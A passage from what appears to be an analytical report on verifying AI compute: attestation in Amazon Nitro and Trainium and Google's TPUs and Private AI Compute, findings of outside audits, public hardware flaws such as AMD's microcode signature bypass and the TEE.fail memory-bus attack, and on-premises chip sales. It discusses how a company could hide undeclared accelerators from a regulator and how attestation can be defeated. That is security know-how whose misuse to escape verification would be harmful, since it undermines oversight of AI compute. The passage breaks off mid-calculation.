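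According to Pogorelec, devices "will be able to" verify that the server's software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. This most important step was still to come, but if Google delivers it as described, the phone will no longer have to rely solely on possession of a key. A phone that compares an attestation with entries in a public log would detect an unlisted version of the frontend server, but one that accepts any software with Google's signature would not. If the check stops at the frontend server, the user will still have to trust Google about the TPU machine behind it.

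This matters more because Google plans to let the service keep user data instead of always discarding it. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced on September 23 that the service would gain a memory that persists across a user's devices. Google says only the user's devices will hold the keys to the stored data. But a server has to decrypt the data temporarily to use it, and an altered server could then read context the user had built up over months.

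Smaller companies already publish much more of the chain. Miller describes private inference services that release their source code, the hashes of the programs built from it, and attestations from the machines that run them. An outsider can compare all three, and public logs preserve the evidence. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference too.

Their experience also shows that a complete chain has limits. The company teemoon reviewed every software image that one of these services, NEAR AI, had released since July 2026. In August it warned that some control functions in the model-serving software required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from outside requests. It missed a flaw in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run new code. In early November an attacker used both to run malicious code on the service. NEAR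 AI had published the vulnerable software, so comparing hashes could not have revealed the problem.

Another service, Phala, had a breach on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone cannot guarantee that a system has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. Outsiders found some of the problems because they could read the code, and teemoon came close to finding the rest of the NEAR AI attack in time, so these cases do not mean that Google is right to keep its evidence private.

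### Work, customers and chip counts

A regulator may care more about what a machine did after it started than about how it started. For example, a company might have promised not to train a model above a certain size. Neither Amazon's documents nor Google's chain shows what an accelerator is computing. If the same image can both train a prohibited model and answer customers' questions, a Trainium2 instance will have the same register values after a month of either.

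Amazon's free data field offers a partial way around this. The image could include a program that counts training steps, keeps a log, and puts a hash of the log in each attestation document. The Nitro Hypervisor's signature would show that the instance supplied that hash, but not that the log was true. A regulator who had read the program and could match it to PCR4 would have some reason to believe the log. The 0xsequence library uses the same principle to tie a document to one request and one reply. However, the program would depend on the accelerator and its unmeasured firmware to follow its instructions, and it could not detect work on other instances.

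An outsider can also learn little from the evidence about whom the work is for. A NitroTPM document has no field for the account that pays for the instance or for the people who send prompts to the model. Private AI Compute deliberately hides its users' identities from the servers that process their requests. This protects their privacy, but it also means that a regulator could not find out from the attestations whether a banned organisation was using a model.

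Counting chips is harder still, because an attestation can show that a machine exists but not that there are no others. Suppose a company has 25,000 servers with four accelerators each, declares only 20,000 of the servers, and sends the regulator a valid attestation from each of those. None of the attestations is false, but 20,000 accelerators go undeclared. The regulator could not even confirm the declared total of 80,000 accelerators from NitroTPM documents, which do not list the accelerators attached to an instance. One physical server can also run several instances, so the number of documents may differ from the number of machines.

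To find the other 5,000 servers, the regulator would need evidence such as sales records, electricity use or inspections, which doesn't come from the machines the company chooses to show. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. These states cannot assume that reports from either side's chips are true.

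### What each party can verify alone

The table below shows what three kinds of outsider can check and what they must take on trust from Amazon or Google. For Private AI Compute, the customer is the person using the phone. The rival firm competes with the provider or its customer, and sees only public material and whatever the provider or customer chooses to share. The regulator also starts without special access, but may have the legal power to demand it. The entries for Google describe the situation in September 2026, before devices could check the server's software themselves.

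| Party | System | Can verify alone | Must take from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Amazon NitroTPM | Amazon's signature, the freshness of the document, and a match with the customer's own image and command line | The early boot code, the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and the accelerator's firmware; that only genuine Nitro systems hold signing keys |
| Customer | Google Private AI Compute | That the server can use the expected key; on a Pixel phone, when the service was in use | That Keystore and Borg Prime admit only approved servers; the software on those servers; the TPU's firmware |
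| Rival firm | Amazon NitroTPM | Amazon's signature on a document that the customer shares; a match with the image, if the customer also shares enough to rebuild it | Everything the customer must take from Amazon |
| Rival firm | Google Private AI Compute | That a hash is in the ledger and that nobody has removed it since | Which listed software is running, what it does, and whether Google's internal checks passed |
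| Regulator | Amazon NitroTPM | The same as the rival firm; also freshness, if it can require the customer to include a random number it has chosen | Everything the customer must take from Amazon; also the number of accelerators and who rents them |
| Regulator | Google Private AI Compute | The same ledger entries as the rival firm | The attestations and reference values, unless Google grants access; also the number of TPUs and the work they do |

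## What auditors and independent researchers have found

Contracted firms and independent researchers have examined parts of Google's and Amazon's systems. A contracted firm may see internal documents and source code, but its client decides what to share. Independent researchers choose their own targets but can study only what they can buy, rent or download.

### Three reviews by NCC Group

NCC Group has published three reviews of these systems, and Google or Amazon paid for each. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023, French edition) covers Nitro's administrative commands. *Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk* (Visinescu, 2024) covers disk encryption in Google's cloud. The third review, which Google commissioned in 2025, covers Private AI Compute.

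| | Nitro | Hyperdisk | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Amazon | Google | Google |
| Date of report | April 2023 | May 2024 | November 2025 |
| Effort | Several weeks of discussion and analysis, and further work over several months | 10 person-days | 100 person-days, by ten consultants |
| Access | Interviews, internal documents, screen sharing | Internal documents | Internal documents, some source code, walkthroughs, screen sharing |
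| Main exclusions | Nitro Cards, firmware, hypervisor, physical security | Source code | AMD's TEE platform, phone apps |
| Result | The design supports all seven claims | No issues | 11 findings, none of high or critical risk |

### Amazon's seven claims about Nitro

Amazon asked NCC Group in late 2022 to assess seven claims about the commands its staff use to maintain Nitro servers. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists them in English:

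1. No employee can log in to a host.
2. No administrative command can reach customers' content on a host.
3. Employees have no mechanism to reach content on a server's own storage or on encrypted disks.
4. Employees have no mechanism to reach encrypted data that crosses the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
6. Amazon always logs access to these commands.
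7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven claims. They interviewed several senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents on an Amazon system without taking copies. They did not examine the implementation in depth or test it hands-on, so they could find a claim unsupported only if the design did not support it. They could not confirm that what Amazon told them was accurate or that the system Amazon built matches the design.

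The exclusions matter because they include most of the components that enforce the claims. For example, the claim that nobody can log in to a host depends on the hypervisor and the firmware, and the reviewers assessed neither.

AWS's white paper does not explain what would stop one engineer from pushing out a malicious update. In their review, Redford and Kuan concluded that Amazon's procedures would prevent even a Nitro developer or an authorised operator from inserting unauthorised functions. Quotas also limit how many machines one person's commands can affect in a given period. The design does not allow an instance to have its own patches or software version, so it would be harder to target a single customer secretly.

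All of this concerns employees who act against Amazon's wishes, not updates that Amazon approves. Redford and Kuan also gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or departures from policy, whether voluntary or forced. Their review therefore would not cover a secret government order.

Amazon's description of the result is too strong. Liguori writes that the report "validates" the seven statements, and quotes NCC Group's finding of no gaps in the system. That finding begins with the qualifier "As a matter of design". The review also predates Trainium2, and its stated scope includes no accelerators.

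### Google's disk encryption

Hyperdisk is a storage service that Google's customers reach over the network. In its confidential mode, the key that encrypts a customer's disk should exist unencrypted only in a hardware security module and in a TEE on an AMD processor. Google asked NCC Group to confirm that the key never appears unencrypted elsewhere and that nobody can extract it from either place.

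Visinescu found no problems and wrote that NCC Group had "verified" both properties. That word is too strong for a review of architecture documents. Google also asked NCC Group to omit some details from the report to protect its intellectual property, so readers cannot follow the whole argument.

Visinescu relied partly on two deeper audits of the firmware behind AMD's TEE. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, spent several months on the first and published it in 2022. NCC Group spent 90 person-days on the second in 2023. Both teams had access to AMD's code, and AMD fixed the problems they found. The Hyperdisk review did not repeat this work, so its conclusion depended on the AMD processor keeping the key safe.

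### Private AI Compute

NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute between April and September 2025, according to its *Public Report* (2025). The reviewers spent 21 of their 100 person-days on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography that protects connections between the phone and the servers, and 44 on selected components, such as the relays, the transparency log and the frontend server's source code. They spent the remaining 15 on the public report.

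The reviewers covered the hardened TPU platform only at the level of architecture. They had 21 days for it and at least five other parts of the system, so an equal split would have given the platform three or four days. They excluded the AMD platform, whose TEEs protect the other servers that handle users' data. The review is therefore good evidence about some of Google's software but weak evidence about the hardware it runs on.

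NCC Group rated three of its 11 findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. One finding concerned timing. A phone contacts Google to obtain an anonymous token before it sends a request through the relays. Someone at Google who compared the two times might work out who had sent the request, especially if few people were using the service. Google replied that its many simultaneous users make such matching difficult. The reviewers agreed that this helps, but still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, because a lone insider could conceivably exploit it and Google would be unlikely to notice.

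The other two medium findings would let an attacker exhaust the memory or other resources of programs that use Google's open-source connection library. NCC Group rated these denial-of-service problems medium in its table of findings but described their overall risk as low in its summary. Google said it was working on both problems.

A smaller problem affected the tool that auditors used to check Google's endorsements of its software. The tool repeated any text a user gave it, so someone could have crafted an input that made a false endorsement look valid on an auditor's screen. Google said it later fixed the tool.

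The reviewers often depended on Google to show them the system. For example, they wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not save a copy of its memory, which could contain users' messages. They read the configuration files but lacked permission to inspect the live systems. Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no copy appeared. The reviewers had to trust the internal tools on that screen, and they could not confirm Google's statement that only those three programs process raw user data.

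They also reviewed more than 370 internal services that the programs may contact, looking for any that might receive private data. They did this quickly and with little background on what each service did, and some links to the services' definitions returned nothing. They judged the rules for administrators' access to be reasonable but did not analyse how Google enforces them. They recommended testing the running system to confirm that the controls work as designed.

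NCC Group disclosed these limits in its report, which contains no sign that Google hid a problem. An outside team would struggle to understand infrastructure of this size in a few months. According to Pogorelec, Google had published another independent audit by September 2026, so it may have since fixed some of these problems.

### The verdict on Google as a whole

NCC Group concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. The main reason for this exception is that the TPU's maker could always extract unencrypted data through a hidden channel in the chip.

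NCC Group's reviewers considered two ways to avoid having to trust the hardware's maker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation divides a task among several independent companies so that no single company sees the data. Both can now handle some simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation. NCC Group therefore expects that users will have to trust the maker for the foreseeable future.

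This argument is convincing for the TPU, but it does not justify the whole design. In NCC Group's example of how Google could expose data in practice, Borg Prime would approve an altered frontend server, with no hidden channel in a chip involved. Google has since said that phones will be able to check the server's software themselves, which would make this much harder.

NCC Group also wrote that it knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt. That was generous, because the same report included Google's plan to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence. Google will always have some power over data on its own chips, but in 2025 it had more than the hardware required.

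### Compliance certificates

Google and Amazon also obtain many compliance reports and certificates, which large customers often require before they sign a contract. Three of the best known are:

- **SOC 2.** An accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company's controls meet a set of criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually of several months.
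- **ISO 27001.** A certification body checks that the company has a working system for managing information security, with procedures for assessing risks and correcting failures.
- **FedRAMP.** This is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Assessors compare a service with a long list of federal security requirements and, in the traditional process, also try to break in.

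These assessments help guard against careless or dishonest staff. An auditor who samples access records might find that an engineer who left in March still had access in May. However, assessors do not normally read an accelerator's firmware or compare a chip with its design. They may check that the company follows its procedure for approving updates, but a harmful update approved through that procedure could go unnoticed. Each assessment also covers only certain services, so a customer has to check whether it includes the TPU or Trainium service in question.

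Some certificates cover a single device and involve closer examination. The hardware security module that Google uses for Hyperdisk, made by the chip company Marvell, is certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, two schemes in which laboratories test the product itself. The certificates are good evidence about the module but not about the servers that use it.

### Trail of Bits on Nitro Enclaves

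Trail of Bits, a security auditing firm, has published three sets of notes advising developers on Nitro Enclaves. Amazon does not appear to have commissioned them. The February 2024 notes, *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, cover the images from which enclaves start.

Amazon supplies ready-made files for building an image, including a kernel, a start-up program and a driver that communicates with the hypervisor. Trail of Bits compared the files on an Amazon instance with the copies in a public repository and with files it had compiled from Amazon's published source code. The kernel on the instance matched the one in the repository, but the one Trail of Bits compiled was different, probably because it used another configuration. The start-up program and the driver each had a different hash in all three versions.

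Something as minor as a different compiler version can change a hash, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. But it means that customers cannot confirm the origin of these files by rebuilding them, and have to either trust Amazon's versions or analyse the differences by hand.

Trail of Bits also examined how the hypervisor reads an image, because this determines the measurements in the attestation. Amazon had published neither the code for this step nor a specification of the image format, so Trail of Bits made small changes to valid images and observed which ones would start. It found that the hypervisor and Amazon's public inspection tool read images differently and may produce different measurements from the same file. It advised customers not to use the tool on images from people they do not trust. It also found a weakness in how the hypervisor combines the parts of an image into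 one measurement, but knew of no way to exploit it.

The firm's broadest conclusion was that "if AWS is compromised or acts maliciously, it's game over," because Amazon owns both the attestation key and the infrastructure. By contrast, with Intel's SGX, an older TEE, a cloud company runs the server but Intel holds the attestation key.

In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (September 2024), Trail of Bits considers how someone might attack a running enclave. The firm had to assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly. It also examined whether one customer could learn another's secrets through the cache, a small, fast memory that a processor's cores can share. AWS states in its white paper that different instances never share the last level of cache at the same time, but Trail of Bits found little more information to support this.

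Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (August 2026) discusses Amazon's key management service, KMS. Suppose a hospital sends records to a model company after checking the company's enclave. If the company's key policy also lets an employee use the key directly, that employee can decrypt the records without using the enclave, even if the enclave runs exactly the software the company published.

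The company could show the hospital its policy and then block all further changes to it. However, customers can ask Amazon's support staff to restore a default policy. Trail of Bits did not know how Amazon authenticates such requests, and knew of no public log that would let outsiders notice a change. It also warned that an Amazon insider could in theory interfere with the exchange between an enclave and KMS, because KMS probably decrypts the connection outside its hardware security modules.

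These later notes are more relevant to Trainium than the first ones. The findings about enclave images do not apply to Trainium, because a Trainium chip cannot be part of an enclave. But a Trainium2 instance can also obtain keys from KMS by presenting an attestation, so the weakness in key policies applies to it. Its users must also trust the hypervisor. Trail of Bits did not report breaking Nitro's isolation, which is mildly reassuring, but it was working without the hypervisor's code.

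### A flaw in AMD's signature check

Manufacturers can correct faults in a processor by updating its microcode, the low-level software inside it. AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed. In September 2024, five Google researchers told AMD that they could get around this check.

The flaw in AMD's microcode signature check came from an elementary mistake in cryptography. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the researchers' explanation. To check a signature, the processor first reduces the microcode to a short value. Instead of a proper hash function, AMD used a function that is safe for this purpose only while its key stays secret, even though every processor had to contain the key. The researchers found that AMD had taken the key from a worked example in a public US standard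 and had used it from the first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth. They could therefore produce microcode that AMD had never approved but that the processor would accept.

AMD rated the flaw as high severity. An attacker needs administrator access to the machine to exploit it, and could then read or alter a VM inside AMD's TEE. On an ordinary server, this would give administrators little extra power because they already control almost everything, but the TEE was meant to protect VMs from administrators, and the flaw undermined that protection.

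AMD sent a fix to its customers in December 2024, and Google and AMD announced the flaw on February 3, 2025, 131 days after Google reported it. Google had made an exception to its disclosure policy to give AMD this time. The news leaked in January, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page. Tavis Ormandy, one of the researchers, wrote that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with". In April 2025 AMD added the fifth Zen generation to its list of affected products.

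A year later, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still warned that an operating-system update could not fully solve the problem. Owners also need new boot firmware from their computer's manufacturer. Cloud customers cannot install this firmware themselves, but AMD says a VM can confirm from its attestation report that the machine has the fix, so customers do not have to rely on the cloud company's assurance.

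The flaw also shows how much an audit's result depends on its scope. It affected the kind of AMD TEE that protects Hyperdisk's keys, and Google reported it only four months after NCC Group's review. An administrator of Google's storage servers who knew of the flaw might have reached the keys, although Visinescu had written that customers could "rest assured" that only they had access to their data. There is no public evidence that anyone did reach them. The two earlier audits probably missed the flaw because they concentrated on the TEE's firmware, while the flaw was in the processor's ROM.

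### Physical attacks on TEEs

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on TEEs from Intel and AMD. They assumed an attacker with physical access to the server.

Researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The traffic was encrypted, but SC Media reports that Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. The researchers recovered secret keys from the resulting patterns.

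Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that a verifier would have trusted. Someone with such a key can sign a false report about what a machine is running. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could also use the stolen keys to undermine the TEE on Nvidia's GPUs and run AI workloads with no protection. Two other physical attacks on TEEs had become public weeks earlier.

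AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its TEE is not meant to withstand physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel does not plan a fix either. AMD's position is consistent with its technical documents, but customers may not realise how much it excludes.

A rogue technician would find the attack difficult, because they would have to open a server in a guarded building, install the device and remove it without anyone noticing. The company that owns the building could take its time. A signature from AMD or Intel is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the customer distrusts the company that has the machine. A second company's signature still helps, because the cloud company would have to carry out an attack instead of just issuing a false statement, but the attack is now cheap.

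TPUs and Trainium chips are less exposed to this technique because their main memory is inside the chip's package. But their host servers have ordinary memory, and so do the AMD servers that handle users' messages in Private AI Compute before a TPU receives them. NCC Group's reviews do not show how well Google's and Amazon's systems would resist such an attack, because one excluded the AMD platform and another excluded physical security.

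### The lack of studies of TPU and Trainium firmware

No independent study of the firmware in Google's data-centre TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips appears to be public as of December 2026. The closest is NCC Group's Google-funded review of the hardened TPU platform's architecture, which did not examine the chip's firmware in detail.

The most likely explanation is a lack of access. Anyone can buy an AMD processor and destroy it in a laboratory experiment. A researcher who rents a TPU or a Trainium chip can send it work but cannot open the server, copy the firmware from its flash memory or watch it start. Google's sales of TPUs for customers' own sites could change this, if the buyers allow such research and their contracts permit it.

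Unpublished studies may also exist. A customer as large as Anthropic could probably insist on an examination, and might have to keep the results confidential. Outside researchers may have reported flaws that Google or Amazon then fixed quietly. Google can update the TPUs in its own data centres without telling anyone why, whereas AMD could not have kept its microcode flaw secret for long, because other companies had to install the fix on their own machines.

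The lack of published flaws in these chips' firmware is very weak evidence that it is sound. AMD began selling Zen processors in 2017, and the flaw in their signature check did not become public until 2025, even though millions of people owned one. A similar flaw in a chip that few outsiders can examine could easily remain unpublished for longer.

The lack of studies also does not show that the firmware is bad. Google and Amazon employ very capable security engineers, and Google's engineers found the flaw in AMD's processors. Attackers, like researchers, would have trouble obtaining a chip to practise on. A customer who trusts Google or Amazon can reasonably count this restricted access as an advantage.

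Google found the AMD flaw because it was a major customer with the processors, the expertise and a strong reason to check another company's work. The firms that rent TPUs and Trainium chips may have the expertise and the reason, but most have never had physical access to the chips, so those that doubt the cloud company itself usually cannot check its work in the same way.

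## Google and Amazon chips in other companies' data centres

Most companies that use TPUs rent remote access to them from Google, but a few now have them in their own buildings. Google delivered TPUs to customers' data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips too. A buyer with the machine on its own premises can check it and attack it in ways that a tenant cannot.

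### Chips delivered, ordered and announced

Reports of these deals often combine machines already running with those contracted for later years. The deliveries so far are probably small. According to Ghoshal, Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent Alphabet, said in July that the company had begun to record a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027. She did not name the buyers. Google still keeps most of its TPUs, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that its own AI development gets priority. Vahdat's count of nearly 100 TPU customers includes everyone who uses the chips, so most may be renting them.

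Meta is the best-known company reported to have TPUs on its premises. In October, the Tom's Hardware article *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that the chips were serving AI models in production, using a new version of a program called SGLang. The news came from a Google post about software, so it doesn't show who owns and maintains the machines or how their firmware gets updated.

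In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for racks of Ironwood TPUs and disclosed that it had placed a second order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026. Parekh attributes roughly $400 billion of TPU commitments to Anthropic, but that figure presumably includes years of rented capacity. Epoch AI found that cloud partners own nearly all of Anthropic's computing capacity, which suggests that few, if any, of these racks had become Anthropic's property.

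Other arrangements are still plans. Oracle intends to offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027 and would be the first rival of Google to do so (Hale, 2026, *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*). Google also has a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone to supply TPU capacity. Shared ownership alone would change little. If Google's staff run the venture's machines and Google's systems control which machines may join the network, Google keeps the roles it has in its own cloud.

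### Amazon's machines in customers' buildings

Amazon has put its own servers in customers' buildings for years, under the name Outposts. The customer supplies the room, the power and the physical security, while Amazon owns the rack and runs it remotely.

Outposts need extra protection because Amazon's guards are not there. Every Nitro server protects its firmware drive with a TPM and secure boot, and on an Outpost AWS adds a small removable device called the Nitro Security Key. A customer who returns a rack can destroy the key to make the data left inside unreadable. The key works well against someone who steals a drive or buys a discarded server, but much less well against someone who tampers with the rack while it is running and the key is in place.

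Outposts mainly provide ordinary computing. With AI Factories, announced in December 2025, Amazon installs its own Trainium AI chips and Nvidia GPUs in a customer's data centre and operates them as a private section of its cloud for that customer. The largest announced project is with the Saudi company HUMAIN, for up to 150,000 accelerators. That number is a planned maximum for Nvidia's and Amazon's chips combined, so it doesn't show how many Trainium chips have reached Riyadh.

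In an AI Factory, the customer could cut the power or the network cable, but Amazon would still control the software. Direct sales of Trainium, which Amazon plans to start in late 2027, could leave Amazon with less control. How much less depends largely on whether buyers also get Nitro. The Nitro Controller takes its commands from Amazon's control plane. If Amazon keeps that connection to the machines it sells, it can still install a new hypervisor on them. Otherwise, it will have to write firmware that takes commands from the buyer. A buyer who gets Trainium without Nitro would have to secure the host itself, and Amazon's claims about operator access would no longer apply.

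### What AMD adds in the TPU 8tx

On November 9, 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, intended for confidential work. It is more accurately described as a new system built from existing chips, though Dotson (2026) calls it a chip in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* explains that it uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor as the host instead of Google's own Axion.

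AMD says its processors are "now powering" the 8tx (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*), but Google Cloud still lists the system as coming soon. Both can be true if the machines exist but Google is still testing them. TechRadar cites a report that connects the choice of processor to Google's qualification schedule for 2027. Customers cannot yet check any of the claims about the system themselves.

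AMD's encrypted virtualisation keeps a VM's private memory unreadable to the host's software. Until recently it also kept accelerators from reading that memory, so the VM had to copy its data into a shared area that both the accelerator and the host could read. The VM could encrypt the data first, but the accelerator would then need its own way to decrypt it before computing on it. Copying the data also takes time.

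AMD (2023) described a solution in a white paper, and AMD now calls it Trusted I/O. The paper does not mention TPUs, but its design closely matches AMD's description of the 8tx. It works roughly as follows:

1. A security processor inside the EPYC chip opens an encrypted channel to a security module in the accelerator.
2. The two agree on keys for the PCIe link between them. Only the accelerator and the EPYC's own PCIe port can then read the traffic, so a switch or a probe on the link sees only encrypted data.
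3. The accelerator locks its configuration. The host's software cannot change it while the customer's VM examines it.
4. The VM receives the accelerator's certificates, which identify the device and its manufacturer. It also receives a report with measurements of the device's configuration, from which it can tell whether the firmware is recent enough, and a description of how the device's controls appear in memory.
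5. If the VM accepts all this, the security processor lets the accelerator read and write the VM's private memory directly.

AMD vouches for the first part of this chain with a signature, which can show that the EPYC processor is genuine and that a VM with a particular measurement is running on it. If Google signed a hypervisor that copied customers' memory, the copy would be encrypted with keys that Google does not hold. This is a large improvement for customers who rent TPUs, because nothing Google has described would prevent a hypervisor from making a readable copy on an ordinary TPU host. Outsiders can also examine some of AMD's work, since AMD (2023) published the source code for its encrypted virtualisation in August 2023.

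AMD does not vouch for the TPU. Google makes the TPU, so the TPU's certificates presumably lead back to Google. Google also signs the firmware and knows what its measurements should be. If Google altered the firmware to copy a customer's model, the EPYC processor would deliver the TPU's new measurement unchanged, but a VM that accepted any firmware with Google's signature would still send the TPU the model. A VM that accepted only one particular hash would refuse, but its owner would need some reason to think that hash belonged to harmless firmware.

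Data inside the TPU is also protected differently. According to AMD, prompts and model weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the accelerator, with "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. The TPU therefore works on readable data, and Google's circuits have to keep everyone else out. Gibson quotes Mark Lohmeyer, who runs computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, on customers' need to keep data private "even from the underlying infrastructure". AMD's hardware supports that privacy well on the host, but the TPU is also infrastructure, and privacy there depends on Google.

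A large model needs many TPUs at once, and the 8tx connects them through a Google network called Boardfly. AMD's white paper covers the link between a processor and its accelerator, but not a separate network between accelerators. Google would be responsible for protecting the traffic on Boardfly.

The 8tx has the same silicon as the 8t, so the 8t must already have most of the circuits that the scheme requires, unless Google put them in a separate chip on the board. Gupta and Mugazambi don't mention these circuits.

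TechRadar noted in mid-November that key security details were still unpublished, and Tom's Hardware reported that Google had given no specifications, prices or shipping dates. Before putting a valuable model on the system, a sceptical customer would want to know whether its own VM receives the TPU's report or only Google's assessment of it, where to find trustworthy firmware hashes, and whether the Boardfly traffic is encrypted.

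### Why Google did not use Axion

Google has not directly said why it chose AMD over Axion, which hosts the ordinary 8t and 8i. TechRadar suggests that Axion wasn't ready, since all of Google's confidential VMs run on AMD or Intel processors. Google's security experts have also reviewed AMD's firmware in depth, and Google would have had to qualify an equivalent on Axion from scratch. This is the most convincing explanation so far, but it is an inference. AMD's advertised compatibility with software written for x86 processors, the family that includes AMD's and Intel's chips, may also have mattered.

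Using an AMD host helps customers, whatever the reason for it. With an Axion host, Google would have endorsed both the processor and the TPU, and the 8tx would have protected customers mainly from rogue employees. TechRadar describes AMD as a crucial part of the root of trust for TPUs outside Google's buildings. That is fair for the host, but customers still have to rely on Google for the TPU, which does most of the computation.

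### Four arrangements compared

The design of a TPU now involves several companies. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Broadcom is said to have co-designed the TPU 8t, while MediaTek is apparently leading work on the 8i.

The table shows who holds the main roles in four arrangements. Entries marked "presumably" assume that Google and Amazon keep signing firmware and certifying identities after a sale, as chip makers usually do.

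| Role | TPU in Google's cloud | TPU 8tx in Google's cloud | TPU at a customer's site | Trainium at a customer's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Google, with Broadcom or MediaTek | Google, with Broadcom, for the TPU; AMD for the host processor | Google, with Broadcom or MediaTek | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip |
| Firmware signer | Google | Google for the TPU; AMD for the host's security processor | Presumably Google | Presumably Amazon |
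| Operator | Google | Google | The buyer, or a company it hires | Amazon in an AI Factory; perhaps the buyer once direct sales begin |
| Endorser | Google | AMD for the host processor; presumably Google for the TPU | Presumably Google | Presumably Amazon |
| Holder of physical access | Google | Google | The buyer | The customer, and Amazon's technicians in an AI Factory |

TechRadar reports that Google will let selected customers deploy the 8tx in their own data centres. This would combine the middle two columns, because the customer would run the machine, AMD would endorse the host and Google would endorse the TPU.

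### What a separate operator can find out

A company that hosts TPUs in its own data centre also runs the network around them. If Google altered the firmware of a TPU in its own cloud to copy a tenant's model, the copy would never have to leave Google's network, which the tenant can't monitor. At Meta, the copy would have to pass through Meta's network, where Meta can record and block traffic. Leaking a terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, which gives Meta a reasonable chance of noticing. Monitoring is still an imperfect defence, because a 32-byte decryption key would be far easier to hide.

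The operator also has its own records of when each update arrived and which machines received it, and these may contradict the maker's. If Google said that every customer had the same firmware, two buyers could check this by comparing hashes, unless their contracts forbade it. A buyer might also delay an update that Google had not explained, but this could leave a known flaw unpatched, and Google has not said whether buyers can refuse an update.

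Sales also create records that help regulators count accelerators. In the earlier example, a company has 100,000 accelerators but declares only 80,000. If it had bought them from Google, a regulator could compare the declaration with Google's invoices. The two companies could agree to lie, but each would risk being exposed by the other. When Google builds TPUs for its own use, the outside records are mostly those of its suppliers.

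A company that has TPUs in its own data centre can also study them in a laboratory. Meta designs its own accelerators, so it has engineers who could take a TPU apart, copy its firmware and watch it start. It would also have a strong commercial reason to do so if important products came to depend on TPUs. Google was in much the same position when it found the flaw in AMD's microcode check. An independent laboratory would find a TPU harder to get and to use. The eighth-generation chips need water cooling, so a researcher can't simply plug one into a desktop computer.

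Google still holds the signing key. A buyer is more likely than a tenant to find out afterwards that Google shipped a harmful update, but may be no more able to stop the firmware from starting.

### When the buyer is the attacker

The buyer may itself be the threat. If Google, or an AI company such as Anthropic, lets a bank run one of its models on TPUs in the bank's own building, the bank's data is safer, but the model's developer has to worry that the bank's staff will copy the weights. The staff have access to the machine all day, and the building's guards work for the bank.

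Lohmeyer has argued that the 8tx lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' facilities. The claim is plausible for a technician who logs in to the host or connects an ordinary device to it. It is much less certain for one with laboratory equipment, because the weights would pass through the host's ordinary memory, which is vulnerable to physical attacks like TEE.fail.

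Amazon has a similar difficulty. Its claim that nobody can reach customers' data rests partly on physical security at its own sites. In an AI Factory, the customer controls who enters the room. This matters little if only the customer's own data needs protection, but a model that belongs to someone else loses a layer of protection.

A successful attack at one site could also affect others. Someone who extracted one TPU's identity key could sign false reports in its name until Google found out and revoked the certificate. A flaw in the boot ROM, which no update can repair, would be worse because the same ROM might be in many thousands of chips in Google's own cloud. But if a buyer finds and reports a flaw, Google can remove it from the next generation. The balance of these risks depends on whom one distrusts, since a buyer that doubts Google is better off with the machine in its own building,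 but a developer would prefer it to stay in Google's if the buyer is the one in doubt.

### Selling and renting under US export rules

US export controls treat selling a chip differently from renting one out. The Commerce Department scores chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. Under rules from October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and many other countries, including Saudi Arabia.

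The TPU 8t performs 12,600 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers:

12,600 × 4 = 50,400

Trainium3 performs about 2,520 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

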